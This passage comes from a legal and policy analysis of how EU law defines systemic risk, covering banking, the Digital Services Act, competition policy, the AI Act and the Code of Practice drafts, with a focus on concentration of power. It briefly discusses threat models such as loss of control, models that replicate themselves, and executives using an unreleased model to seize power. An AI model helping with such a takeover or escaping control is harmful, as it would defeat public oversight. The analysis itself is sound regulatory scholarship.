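Other remedies apply to banks that governments consider too important to fail. A bank that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. In November 2011 the FSB published measures against both systemic risk and moral hazard and named the first global systemically important banks, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The latest list, published on 25 November 2026, has 29 banks, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reports in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). Regulators score banks on thirteen indicators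 of size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border business, then sort them into five groups. Banks in the lowest group must hold extra capital worth 1% of their risk-weighted assets, and those in the third group must hold 2%. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the fourth group, and the fifth is empty.

Each bank has to hold its own extra capital, but the amount depends on a judgement about the whole system. In *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) argue that authorities should calibrate such tools for the system and apply them to each institution. This partly answers the objection that no safety plan for one company can remove a structural risk. A regulator who sees every bank's books can at least estimate each bank's importance to the system, which a bank can't work out from its own books. In the EU, the Systemic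 Risk Board collects the data, ranks the risks and issues warnings and recommendations. Nobody on its General Board may hold a position in the financial industry.

The approach has weaknesses. The IMF (2010) warned that capital charges based on systemic risk could rise in a downturn and fall in a boom, so banks would need more capital just when it was hardest to raise. A list of very large banks also does little about a group of small banks that hold the same mortgages. The 2009 guidance cautioned against overly specific criteria because firms would restructure to avoid meeting them, or to meet them if the label meant they would be rescued.

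### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 uses "systemic risk" for something else. The law covers online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services that average at least 45 million active users a month in the EU, about 10% of the population, once the Commission has designated them. Article 34, in the final text from the Council of the EU (2022), requires the provider of such a service to assess any systemic risks that stem from the service's design, functioning or use. The assessment must include four groups of risk:

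1. the spread of illegal content;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection;
3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

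Providers must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing a recommendation algorithm, so these risks reach the fourth grade, a duty to reduce them. They score lower on the second grade, definition, because the law never defines "systemic" and two readers could easily disagree about what harms civic discourse.

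A risk is systemic here mainly because one service reaches so many people. According to the law's preamble, the risks of a service with more than 45 million users may have a disproportionate impact in the EU. Spreading still matters, but it involves posts passing from user to user rather than failure passing from firm to firm, as in banking. Bank regulators most fear events like JPMorgan Chase suddenly ceasing to work, whereas most of the harms in Article 34 would shrink if a large video platform stopped working, because they come from the service while it is running.

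Other policymakers had already widened the term. Hacker and colleagues quote a 2003 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, about risks to systems such as health, transport and telecommunications. That report still concerned systems that society depends on, whereas under the Digital Services Act, harm to many individuals can count as a systemic risk, as when a social network damages teenagers' mental health.

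The platform also assesses itself, and looks only at its own service. Suppose a newspaper gets 15% of its readers from each of five platforms, and all five halve the number of readers they send to it. Each platform would find that it had reduced the newspaper's readership by 7.5%. Together they would have reduced it by 37.5%, but no platform has to calculate that total.

The law provides for an annual report on risks across platforms, which a board of national regulators publishes with the Commission. The first report covers illegal content, dangerous or counterfeit products, the protection of minors and threats to mental well-being, according to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by UKE, Poland's communications regulator. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the report as largely a descriptive compilation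 that falls short of the law's risk-based approach. If this is right, the report has not yet given platform regulators the view of the whole system that bank regulators try to maintain.

Concentrated power is almost absent from the four groups of risks. The preamble acknowledges that very large platforms strongly influence public opinion and online trade, and that network effects help them grow quickly. But a platform's size only determines whether the duties apply to it, and Article 34 does not expressly require the platform to assess whether it has become too powerful. The risk to media pluralism comes closest to covering concentrated power, since one dominant platform could decide which newspapers people see. The preamble also mentions "hampering competition", but as something people might do by misusing the service, for example by sending abusive notices.

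These rules now apply to an AI product. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox after each declared at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to adhere to EU's "very large platform" rules*. All three have until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

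ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users in the EU and counts as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think it is unsettled how far the DSA's duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. They argue that OpenAI should assess how its choice of sources affects news publishers. OpenAI has to deal with two legal meanings of systemic risk, one under the DSA for its service and another under the AI Act for its most advanced models.

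### Structural risk in competition policy

The European Commission had also used the word "structural" for a risk, and in that case it did mean market power. In June 2020 it published *New Competition Tool*, a short paper on a possible new law. Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner for competition, said that current rules did not address "certain structural risks for competition, such as tipping markets" (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Antitrust*, 2020).

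EU competition law forbids companies from making anti-competitive agreements or abusing a dominant position. It largely does not apply to a company that comes to dominate a market without doing either. The Commission described two problems that this leaves unaddressed.

A "structural risk for competition" exists where a market's features, together with the conduct of the companies in it, threaten the remaining competition. The main example is a market that tips. If a service becomes more useful with each new user, a small lead attracts more users, which widens the lead until one company has nearly all the users. This is more likely when users find it hard to leave or to use several rival services at once.

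A "structural lack of competition" exists when the harm has already happened. For instance, a few companies may hold the whole market and watch one another's prices so closely that they stop competing without agreeing to.

The Commission considered four options. Two would have applied only to companies that were already dominant. The other two would have let it intervene because of a market's structure, before any company became dominant. It could have ordered companies to change their behaviour or, where appropriate, imposed structural remedies, such as the sale of part of a business, without having to find that anyone had broken the law. It could not have imposed fines.

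The tool did not require a wrongdoer, so it comes close to the 2019 view of AI risk. It also provides the competition remedy that Zwetsloot and Dafoe left out. The word "structural" probably came from economics, where "market structure" is an old term, rather than from AI research.

The match is imperfect because the Commission's category included deliberate attempts to monopolise a market by anti-competitive means, which the company responsible could stop. The category also covered only market concentration, so it would have excluded a government's surveillance of its citizens or a seizure of power by a company's executives. The Commission never proposed the tool as a separate law, and in December 2020 it proposed the Digital Markets Act, with duties for designated "gatekeeper" platforms.

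### What a drafter of AI law could have borrowed

AI policy could borrow a requirement to show how harm spreads and a test of substitutability from the financial meaning of systemic risk. A regulator could ask how many of a country's banks and hospitals could switch to another model within a week if their supplier failed or changed its terms. The answer would help it assess both outages and market dominance, although the IMF, BIS and FSB found substitutability harder to measure than size. A drafter could also have assigned the assessment to a public body that sees every provider's customers. Extra capital requirements for banks have no obvious equivalent in AI, but the nearest might be a rule that hospitals and other critical users keep a second supplier ready.

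A drafter could have taken from the Digital Services Act a threshold based on the number of users and a list of social harms that count as systemic risks even when the product works as intended. Copying the rest of Article 34 would also have left each provider to assess its own service in isolation.

Only the New Competition Tool treated concentrated market power as a harm in itself. Its useful features were a test applied to the whole market and a power to intervene without proving an infringement. A public authority would have to apply the test and hold the power, since a company has little reason to report its own success as a risk.

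## The AI Act's definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. A risk that doesn't meet all three conditions isn't systemic under the Act, however serious it is.

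### The three conditions

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so it rises whenever a company releases a more capable model. A model that met it in 2024 may fall well short of it in 2026 without having become any safer.

"Specific to" is harder to interpret. On a strict reading, it covers only harms that weaker models could not cause. Help with designing a pathogen would qualify if only the best models can give it. Fake product reviews would not, because small models write them well enough. On a looser reading, the risk only has to grow with capability. The preamble supports the looser reading, because its examples of systemic risk include disinformation and biased output, which fairly weak models also produce.

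Market concentration is hard to classify under either reading. The risk depends on capability if a company dominates because its model is the best available, but it has little to do with capability if the company dominates because it bundles the model with office software that firms already use.

The second condition, a significant impact on the Union market, can be met through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Measuring harm to health or rights by its impact on a market fits the Act's legal basis, which is largely the EU's power to regulate the internal market.

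The definition comes closest to market concentration in its wording on reach. If most of the EU's banks and hospitals build on one model, that model has a significant impact on the market whether or not it makes mistakes. However, a risk in the Act's sense requires a harm, and the definition does not list dependence on a single supplier as one. The phrase "the society as a whole" is vague enough that readers could argue either for or against including such dependence. Power concentration therefore fails the second grade of the yardstick, which is whether two readers would sort the same case the same way.

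The third condition concerns the value chain, the series of companies through which a model reaches its users. Suppose a developer sells access to its model to 12 software firms, which build it into tools that 200 hospitals use to decide which patients are urgent. If the model underrates chest pain in women, the tools at all 200 hospitals will have the same error. Banks that hold the same mortgages are similarly exposed to the same losses.

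Harms that don't travel from supplier to customer fit this condition poorly. If executives used an unreleased model to take power, the harm would not pass through any customers. The phrase "that can be propagated" might qualify only the negative effects listed just before it, in which case a risk that qualified through reach would not have to spread. But an unreleased model has no reach, so its risks would not qualify that way either.

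### How a model enters the category

The Act attaches duties to models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model belongs in the class because its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

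Under the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold.

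That model could still cross the threshold later, because the count is cumulative. According to the part of the preamble reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page, the total includes the computing used to generate artificial training data and for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after the main run. If the company used another 2 × 10^24 operations on these, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply.

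A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its training compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

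This right to object could become more important over time. The threshold is a fixed number, but the definition refers to the most advanced models, so a model can exceed 10^25 operations and still be far behind the leading models. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure.

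Under the second route, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Five describe the model: its number of parameters, its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its performance on benchmarks, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. The other two concern its users. They are the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold, and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market. The Act presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

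A model that passes 10^25 operations is presumed to belong to the class, but passing 10,000 business users settles only one of seven criteria. The number of business users is also a poor measure of market power. A provider with 12,000 business customers has little power over them if its model has ten close competitors, while one with 3,000 may have a great deal if they include every large bank and none could switch within a year. Annex XIII contains no test of substitutability like the one bank regulators use.

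Designating a model because of its reach also conflicts with the Act's definition of systemic risk. If the Commission designated a cheap, mediocre model because half the companies in Europe use it, the provider would have to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But Article 3(65) limits those to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which this model doesn't have. Read literally, the Act would give the provider no risks to assess or mitigate. One sentence in Recital 111 has the same problem, since it attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities" and then accepts significant reach as an alternative. A court would probably avoid this result, perhaps by treating equivalent impact as enough. Still, the drafting suggests that lawmakers had capability in mind and added reach to a concept that was not designed to cover it.

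### What the provider must do

Providers of models in this class have four additional duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* text:

1. evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, that may come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
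3. track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The second duty places systemic risk as a whole at the top of the yardstick because it legally requires an identifiable company to find and reduce the risk. The duty covers a particular concern only if that concern meets the definition in Article 3(65). A company could read that definition in good faith and conclude that it excludes power concentration.

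The duty to report serious incidents helps even less, because a company that slowly becomes indispensable to a country's banks may never cause one. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

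### From "high-impact" models to "systemic risk"

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By autumn 2023, negotiators from the Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states) and the Commission were arguing about foundation models, the large models on which companies build many products. The Parliament had wanted rules for all of them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), it gave up that plan after a negotiating session on 24 October, and the parties seemed close to a tiered approach with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a draft on 5 November.

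An earlier version of the tiers treated reach separately. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper from October, urged negotiators to reject a proposed tier for "general purpose systems at scale". Google also warned that in such a young field the proposed thresholds might be poor proxies for risk. The company had an interest in the outcome, as its products were likely to fall into any tier based on scale, but the warning was reasonable. The final Act has no separate tier for widely used systems. It keeps only the mention of reach in Article 3(65) and the two user criteria in Annex XIII.

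The talks stalled on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter rules for foundation models, including the stricter regime for "high-impact" models that the Parliament and the Spanish presidency had proposed (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The three governments wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said on 15 November that taking foundation models out of the text and leaving them to later measures might break the deadlock, but was "not the desired scenario" (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*).

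On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers, distinguished general-purpose models from the systems built on them, and proposed codes of practice for models with "systemic risks", according to *EU AI legislation Commission seeks to reinstate framework focusing on AI*. The codes gave the three governments part of what they wanted, but the duties stayed in the law. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that the talks were still deadlocked in late November. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December that included obligations for foundation models, according to SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

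The final Act still selects models mainly by capability, although the label changed from "high-impact foundation model", which describes a kind of model, to "systemic risk", which sounds like a danger to a whole society or economy. It also keeps the older adjective in the term "high-impact capabilities". The negotiators were arguing about which companies should carry extra duties, and the definition of systemic risk still reflects that argument.

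### The wording of Recital 110

Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, explains what lawmakers meant by systemic risk. Recitals guide courts but create no duties of their own. The recital's three sentences, as published by the European Commission, list the possible effects of systemic risks, the factors that influence them, and the dangers that "international approaches" had identified so far.

The third sentence begins its list with risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed on 1 and 2 November 2023, during the negotiations in Brussels. Article 3(64) may also draw on the declaration. Both describe advanced models as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities"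 of the leading models of the day, although the phrase is ordinary enough that two groups of drafters could have chosen it independently.

Most of the remaining list comes from the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code from the same autumn. The recital repeats the code's items on weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models almost word for word, and copies its clumsy phrase "an entire domain activity". Under the G7 code, developers should address risks "whether accidental or intentional". The code mentions "systemic risks" but doesn't define them.

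The law's references to intentional misuse and unintended issues of control therefore restate the two categories, misuse and accident, that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had criticised in 2019. Neither covers the competitive pressure that leads a company to release a model early. An obedient model that strengthens its owner's dominance also falls outside both, because the owner has full control of it and may not be breaking any rules.

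The recital does not specify who commits the misuse, so unlike Google DeepMind's definition of misuse, it can cover a developer's own leaders. But Article 55 would make their own company responsible for assessing the risk.

Other parts of the recital cover more than misuse and accidents. Its first sentence includes any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on "democratic processes, public and economic security", regardless of who caused them or whether anyone intended them. A model that helped a government silence its opponents before an election would have such an effect even if it worked perfectly. A country's dependence on one foreign supplier could plausibly count as a negative effect on economic security. The list is also expressly open-ended.

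The third sentence of Recital 110 covers threats to democracy more narrowly than the G7 code it borrows from. The G7 code lists "threats to democratic values and human rights" as a risk, with disinformation and harm to privacy as examples. Recital 110 lists disinformation and harm to privacy as the risk, and adds "with threats to democratic values and human rights". An attack on democracy that involved neither, such as replacing reluctant officials with AI, would therefore count under the G7 item but not under the EU one. The drafters may not have intended any difference, and the recital's first sentence covers most of the gap, but a company looking for specific risks to test would probably use the list in the third sentence.

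The same list ends with the risk that a particular event could set off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community. This is the closest the recital comes to the banking sense of systemic risk. No one has to intend harm, and the damage may come mostly from links between organisations. But the chain still starts from "a particular event", so the recital is about how far harm might spread after that event. The 2019 article's avalanche comparison was about the steepness of the slope, meaning the conditions that make such an event possible. Slow changes with no starting event, such as the gradual replacement of several suppliers by one, are hard to describe as chain reactions.

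The recital's second sentence covers causes. It lists capability, reach, reliability, autonomy, access to tools, the ease of removing safeguards, "release and distribution strategies" and unspecified other factors. The named factors are all features of a model or of how a company offers it, and the list omits the competition that shapes a company's release strategy. The recital therefore covers a wide range of harms but a narrow range of causes. It never mentions concentrated power, so power concentration does not reach even the lowest grade of the yardstick here.

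### Competition between developers

Suppose three companies each tested new models for eight weeks before release. One cuts this to four weeks and gains customers, and the other two follow. Under Article 55, each company has to assess the risks of its own model, and one might report that shorter testing has made its model riskier. A strict regulator could require such a report, because the article covers the sources of risk and the development stage. But none of the companies has to assess the competitive pressure that led them to shorten testing, and none could end it alone. Bank supervisors try to add up risk across banks, but Articles 51 and 55 don't give anyone that task for AI companies.

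The Act may still weaken the race. All providers of the most capable models have the same duties on the EU market, so a company that tests properly is less likely to lose business to one that doesn't. This is the kind of collective remedy that Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended for use within a country. The Act can therefore reduce a structural risk without recognising it as a systemic one. The effect depends on whether regulators enforce a common minimum, because companies that set their own testing standards can still lower them when their rivals do.

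### National security

Article 2(3) keeps much state use of AI outside the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as public bodies. It does not cover law enforcement, so a system that serves both the police and an intelligence service remains subject to the Act for its police work.

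The distinction has odd results for surveillance. The Act applies if the police use a system to identify people at a protest for reasons of public order, but not if an intelligence service uses the same system on the same crowd for national security alone. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the two purposes are very hard to tell apart. The EU's top court treats a national security threat as serious and present or foreseeable, and a public security threat as more general and permanent. A developer can hardly know in advance which kind of threat its product will be used against. Member states also lack a shared definition of national security, and civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the exception to cover matters such as border control.

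The exception has limits. Vogiatzoglou points out that the court confined the national security exemption in EU law to purely governmental activity in a 2020 case, *La Quadrature du Net*. Article 2(3) extends the exemption to private firms, which arguably conflicts with that ruling, and the court could still narrow the article's scope. EU data protection law still applies when the data came from private companies such as internet providers. Having to build separate products for security agencies and everyone else may also discourage developers.

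The exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models, so a company that sells a model commercially keeps its Article 55 duties when an intelligence agency becomes a customer. Those duties extend to risks from the model's use. The company might therefore have to consider whether its model makes repression easier, while the agency that runs the surveillance has no such duty under the Act. The company would also depend on the agency for information, which the agency has good reasons to withhold.

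### Models that never leave the company

Companies often use a model themselves before they sell it, and sometimes they never sell it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Staff may use such models for legal or personnel work, or to help design the next model. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers this internal use.

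The argument against coverage starts from the definitions. The duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, which normally means supplying it to someone else. The exclusion of research and prototype models in Article 3(63) supports this argument, as does Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development activity before a product goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development.

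The case for coverage relies on Recital 97. A company that wraps its model in a coding tool for its engineers has built an AI system. Using that system in-house can count as putting it into service, because Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use in the Union". Under the recital, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* text, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, finds this argument persuasive for the leading developers, since they generally use their models inside such systems. It reads Article 2(8) as exempting only work done before any deployment, internal or external.

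Recital 97 also exempts models used in purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence removes most of this exemption for the strongest models, those with systemic risk, which should "always be subject to the relevant obligations" because their negative effects could be significant.

The argument for coverage still has weak points. It depends heavily on a recital, which can't create a duty that the articles lack. The words "in the Union" also weaken it, because many leading developers are American and could keep an internal system in the United States. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but the Article 55 duties concern models rather than systems. Apollo Research accepts that some uncertainty remains for general-purpose models.

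A model that a company uses to design its successor and also plans to sell has a weak claim to the research exemption, because it does not serve research alone. Under Recital 25, other AI systems used in research stay within the Act. A model built only to speed up the company's own research, and never meant for sale, would have a stronger claim. That result is uncomfortable because such a model could give its owner a large lead over competitors and governments before outsiders learned of it.

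Pistillo notes that California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their most advanced models. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company whose executives were using an unreleased model to gain power could argue in court that the systemic risk duties had not yet begun. If the company later released the model, it would also have to assess risks from the development stage, but by then the assessment might be of little use.

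### The case for a narrow definition

Kristina Khutsishvili, an AI ethics researcher at Cambridge, argues in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act treats systemic risk as a settled concept when it is still contested. According to Khutsishvili, the law also assumes a causal link between a model's capabilities and systemic risk without demonstrating it. If regulators regard the risk as a technical property of the model, they will respond with technical checks and neglect the institutions and conditions of use that determine whether harm occurs. Khutsishvili would prefer rules with provisional categories that are regularly revised.

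Part of this criticism goes too far. Recital 110 mentions both alignment and control, though only in a borrowed phrase, whereas Khutsishvili writes that the Act does not engage with such ideas. The Act also allows some revision, since the Commission must update the compute threshold and can designate models that fall below it. The objection about institutions is stronger, because Article 51 lets the Commission change the tests for which models count but not what counts as a systemic risk.

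Defenders of the Act can reply that a legal duty needs someone to carry it out and a clear trigger. A regulator can't fine a race between companies, only the companies themselves. The developer is also best placed to act on many risks. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* argued that firms building on a foundation model may be unable to add safeguards its developer left out. A start-up with 20 staff can hardly test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons.

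Training compute has similar practical advantages. The European Commission admits in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It uses compute anyway because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission gives this reasoning for the lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which it uses to identify general-purpose models, but the same reasoning supports the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. A company can know before training ends whether it will cross that threshold, but it could not know in advance whether its model will be "too influential".

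This is a good defence of the trigger, but it does much less to justify the definition. The compute threshold determines which companies have duties, and lawmakers could have kept it while asking those companies to consider a wider range of harms. For example, they could have borrowed the substitutability test from banking and required each provider to tell the AI Office which critical services depend on its model. That duty would have a responsible party and a measurable trigger, and companies would not have to judge whether they had too much power. A broader definition would still need some limit, or providers would have to assess every social change in which AI plays a part. The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" provides a limit, but it leaves out risks that depend mainly on who controls a model and how many alternatives its customers have.

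## Concentration of power in the drafts and final text of the EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is meant to turn the AI Act's definition of systemic risk into something a company can work from. Three drafts preceded the final text, each with its own list of risks. Only the final list mentions concentration of power, as one of many examples in an appendix. A company's obligations regarding this risk depend on a procedure elsewhere in the Code.

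### Four lists of risks

In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Nearest thing to concentrated power in the other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Surveillance; effects on economic security and human agency |
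| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Reliance on a small number of models; surveillance |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Risk to democratic processes |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Concentration of power, by name |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists six compulsory risks, followed by a sentence on further risks that companies "may" identify. These further risks include surveillance, which covers part of what a state could do with AI. A dominant company or a takeover by insiders would have to fit under a general phrase such as "society as a whole".

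Another part of that draft, a set of terms for companies to use when describing a risk, was more open to the structural view than anything that came later. Under these terms, a risk could come from a state, a group, an individual, an AI agent or no clear actor. It could arise suddenly or gradually, and it could grow through feedback loops. Market dominance fits these terms well because it builds gradually, reinforces itself and often has no clear actor behind it. A month later the drafters replaced the neutral terms with features that counted towards a risk being systemic. One of these was speed, so gradual onset now counted against classifying a risk as systemic.

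The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came closer to covering market concentration than any other draft before the final text. It would have committed signatories to considering single points of failure that arise when a whole system relies on "a small number of models". Suppose 70% of Europe's hospitals use one model to decide which patients are urgent. This item would cover a day-long outage of the model, but not a doubling of its price that the hospitals have to pay, because then nothing has failed. Both problems come from the same dependence, so a company that assessed the risk of an outage would have collected most of the facts about its own leverage.

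The second draft also explains how the drafters chose the five compulsory risks. Besides the legal definition and the nature of each risk, they used three practical tests: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether existing work had shown that it could be assessed, and whether it was "assessable at the level of model providers". They encouraged companies to use the same tests when looking for other risks.

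Market concentration does badly on the last of these. A provider may know that 900 hospitals use its model but not whether 50 or 800 of them keep a second supplier, and its power over them depends mostly on that number. The test about existing work is somewhat circular, because companies have little reason to develop ways of measuring their own power until someone requires it. But the drafters also accepted that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not mitigate it. On that basis, power concentration could have reached the third grade of the yardstick, a duty to assess, without reaching the fourth.

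In March 2025 the drafters removed all three practical tests, saying that such considerations could change and might depend on a signatory's circumstances. They also removed the item on reliance on a few models, along with surveillance and human agency. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives two reasons for the shorter compulsory list. The drafters wanted to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also thought some serious risks they had considered for that list were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including those on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

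The drafters' explanation is about risks they had once considered making compulsory, such as discrimination, and no published draft had put concentrated power in that group. The text therefore doesn't support the conclusion that they had considered concentrated power and left it to competition law. The reference to the Digital Markets Act may mean that they had market power in mind, but they didn't say so.

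### Critics who wanted opposite things

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, criticised the third draft a week after it appeared. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) is about fundamental rights and doesn't discuss concentrated power, but much of its argument applies to both. CDT thought the drafters had read the Act too narrowly. In their reading, a model first had to be advanced enough to fall under the rules, and then each optional risk had to be specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. CDT wanted the scale of a model's use to count as well, since a model used in thousands of products can make an old problem much bigger without having any new ability.

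CDT also argued that at least one kind of discrimination meets the drafters' own test of growing with a model's capability. It cited research in which larger models were more prejudiced against African-American English even though they were better at understanding it. CDT also disputed that other laws would cover the dropped risks, because many of the duties in those laws don't apply to a company that only develops a model.

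Making a risk optional also meant that companies didn't have to define an unacceptable level for it, and outside evaluators had to check it only if the company had selected it. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups added that the draft would make a poor model for later technical standards, because it mentioned fundamental rights for information only and didn't show where an investigation should start.

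Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, had objected to the compulsory list from the start. In *EU AI Act* (2024), a post on the first draft, the company argued that the list followed the priorities of a few large developers, whose safety policies already covered the same topics. In its view, the list missed the most likely source of systemic harm, which was companies putting immature AI into everything until it becomes a kind of universal infrastructure. It gave the example of the global computer outage that followed a failure at the security firm CrowdStrike. The second draft, which had a new item on reliance on a few models, came out a week after the post. Hugging Face had sent its comments to the drafters earlier, so they may have had some influence, but the drafters did not credit anyone.

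Hugging Face's objection to the third draft bears more directly on power. In *EU AI Act* (2025), it warned that the compulsory list of four risks could itself concentrate the industry. It thought only cyber offence had plausible scenarios and workable measurements at the time. For the others, a rich company could produce results that looked relevant, while a small one that relied on shared, open research could not. If the tests cost €4 million, for example, they would add 1% to a development budget of €400 million but 10% to one of €40 million.

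The drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules. Hugging Face replied that smaller teams were already building models with state-of-the-art performance. Its business depends on such teams, but its concern has a basis, because the chairs themselves later warned that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. However, the final text allows small and mid-sized companies simpler ways to comply, and lets any company skip some tests for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed.

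CDT wanted the Code to require companies to test for more risks, Hugging Face wanted fewer, and the drafters kept the number at four. This dispute is awkward for anyone worried about market concentration, because a long list of compulsory tests would probably help the largest companies most, even if the list included concentration of power.

### What Measure 2.1 requires

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, starts Appendix 1.1 with five broad types of risk from the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then gives a long list of examples, which starts with major accidents, includes privacy, non-human welfare, economic security and "risks from concentration of power", and ends with various kinds of illegal or hateful content. The text doesn't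 define "concentration of power" or specify whose power it means.

The chairs and vice-chairs issued a statement with the final text, which is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The statement mentions difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but does not explain why they added concentration of power to the examples. They also asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", a reading of the law that would make the new example harder to use.

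The force of the phrase comes from Measure 2.1, which tells signatories how to identify systemic risks. The four specified systemic risks count automatically. For all other risks, a signatory has to take three steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. It "will draw upon" the examples in Appendix 1.1, and it takes into account general research, what it knows about its own and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office.
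2. It analyses the nature of each risk on the list, using Appendix 1.2, and the sources of each risk, using Appendix 1.3.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks stemming from the model.

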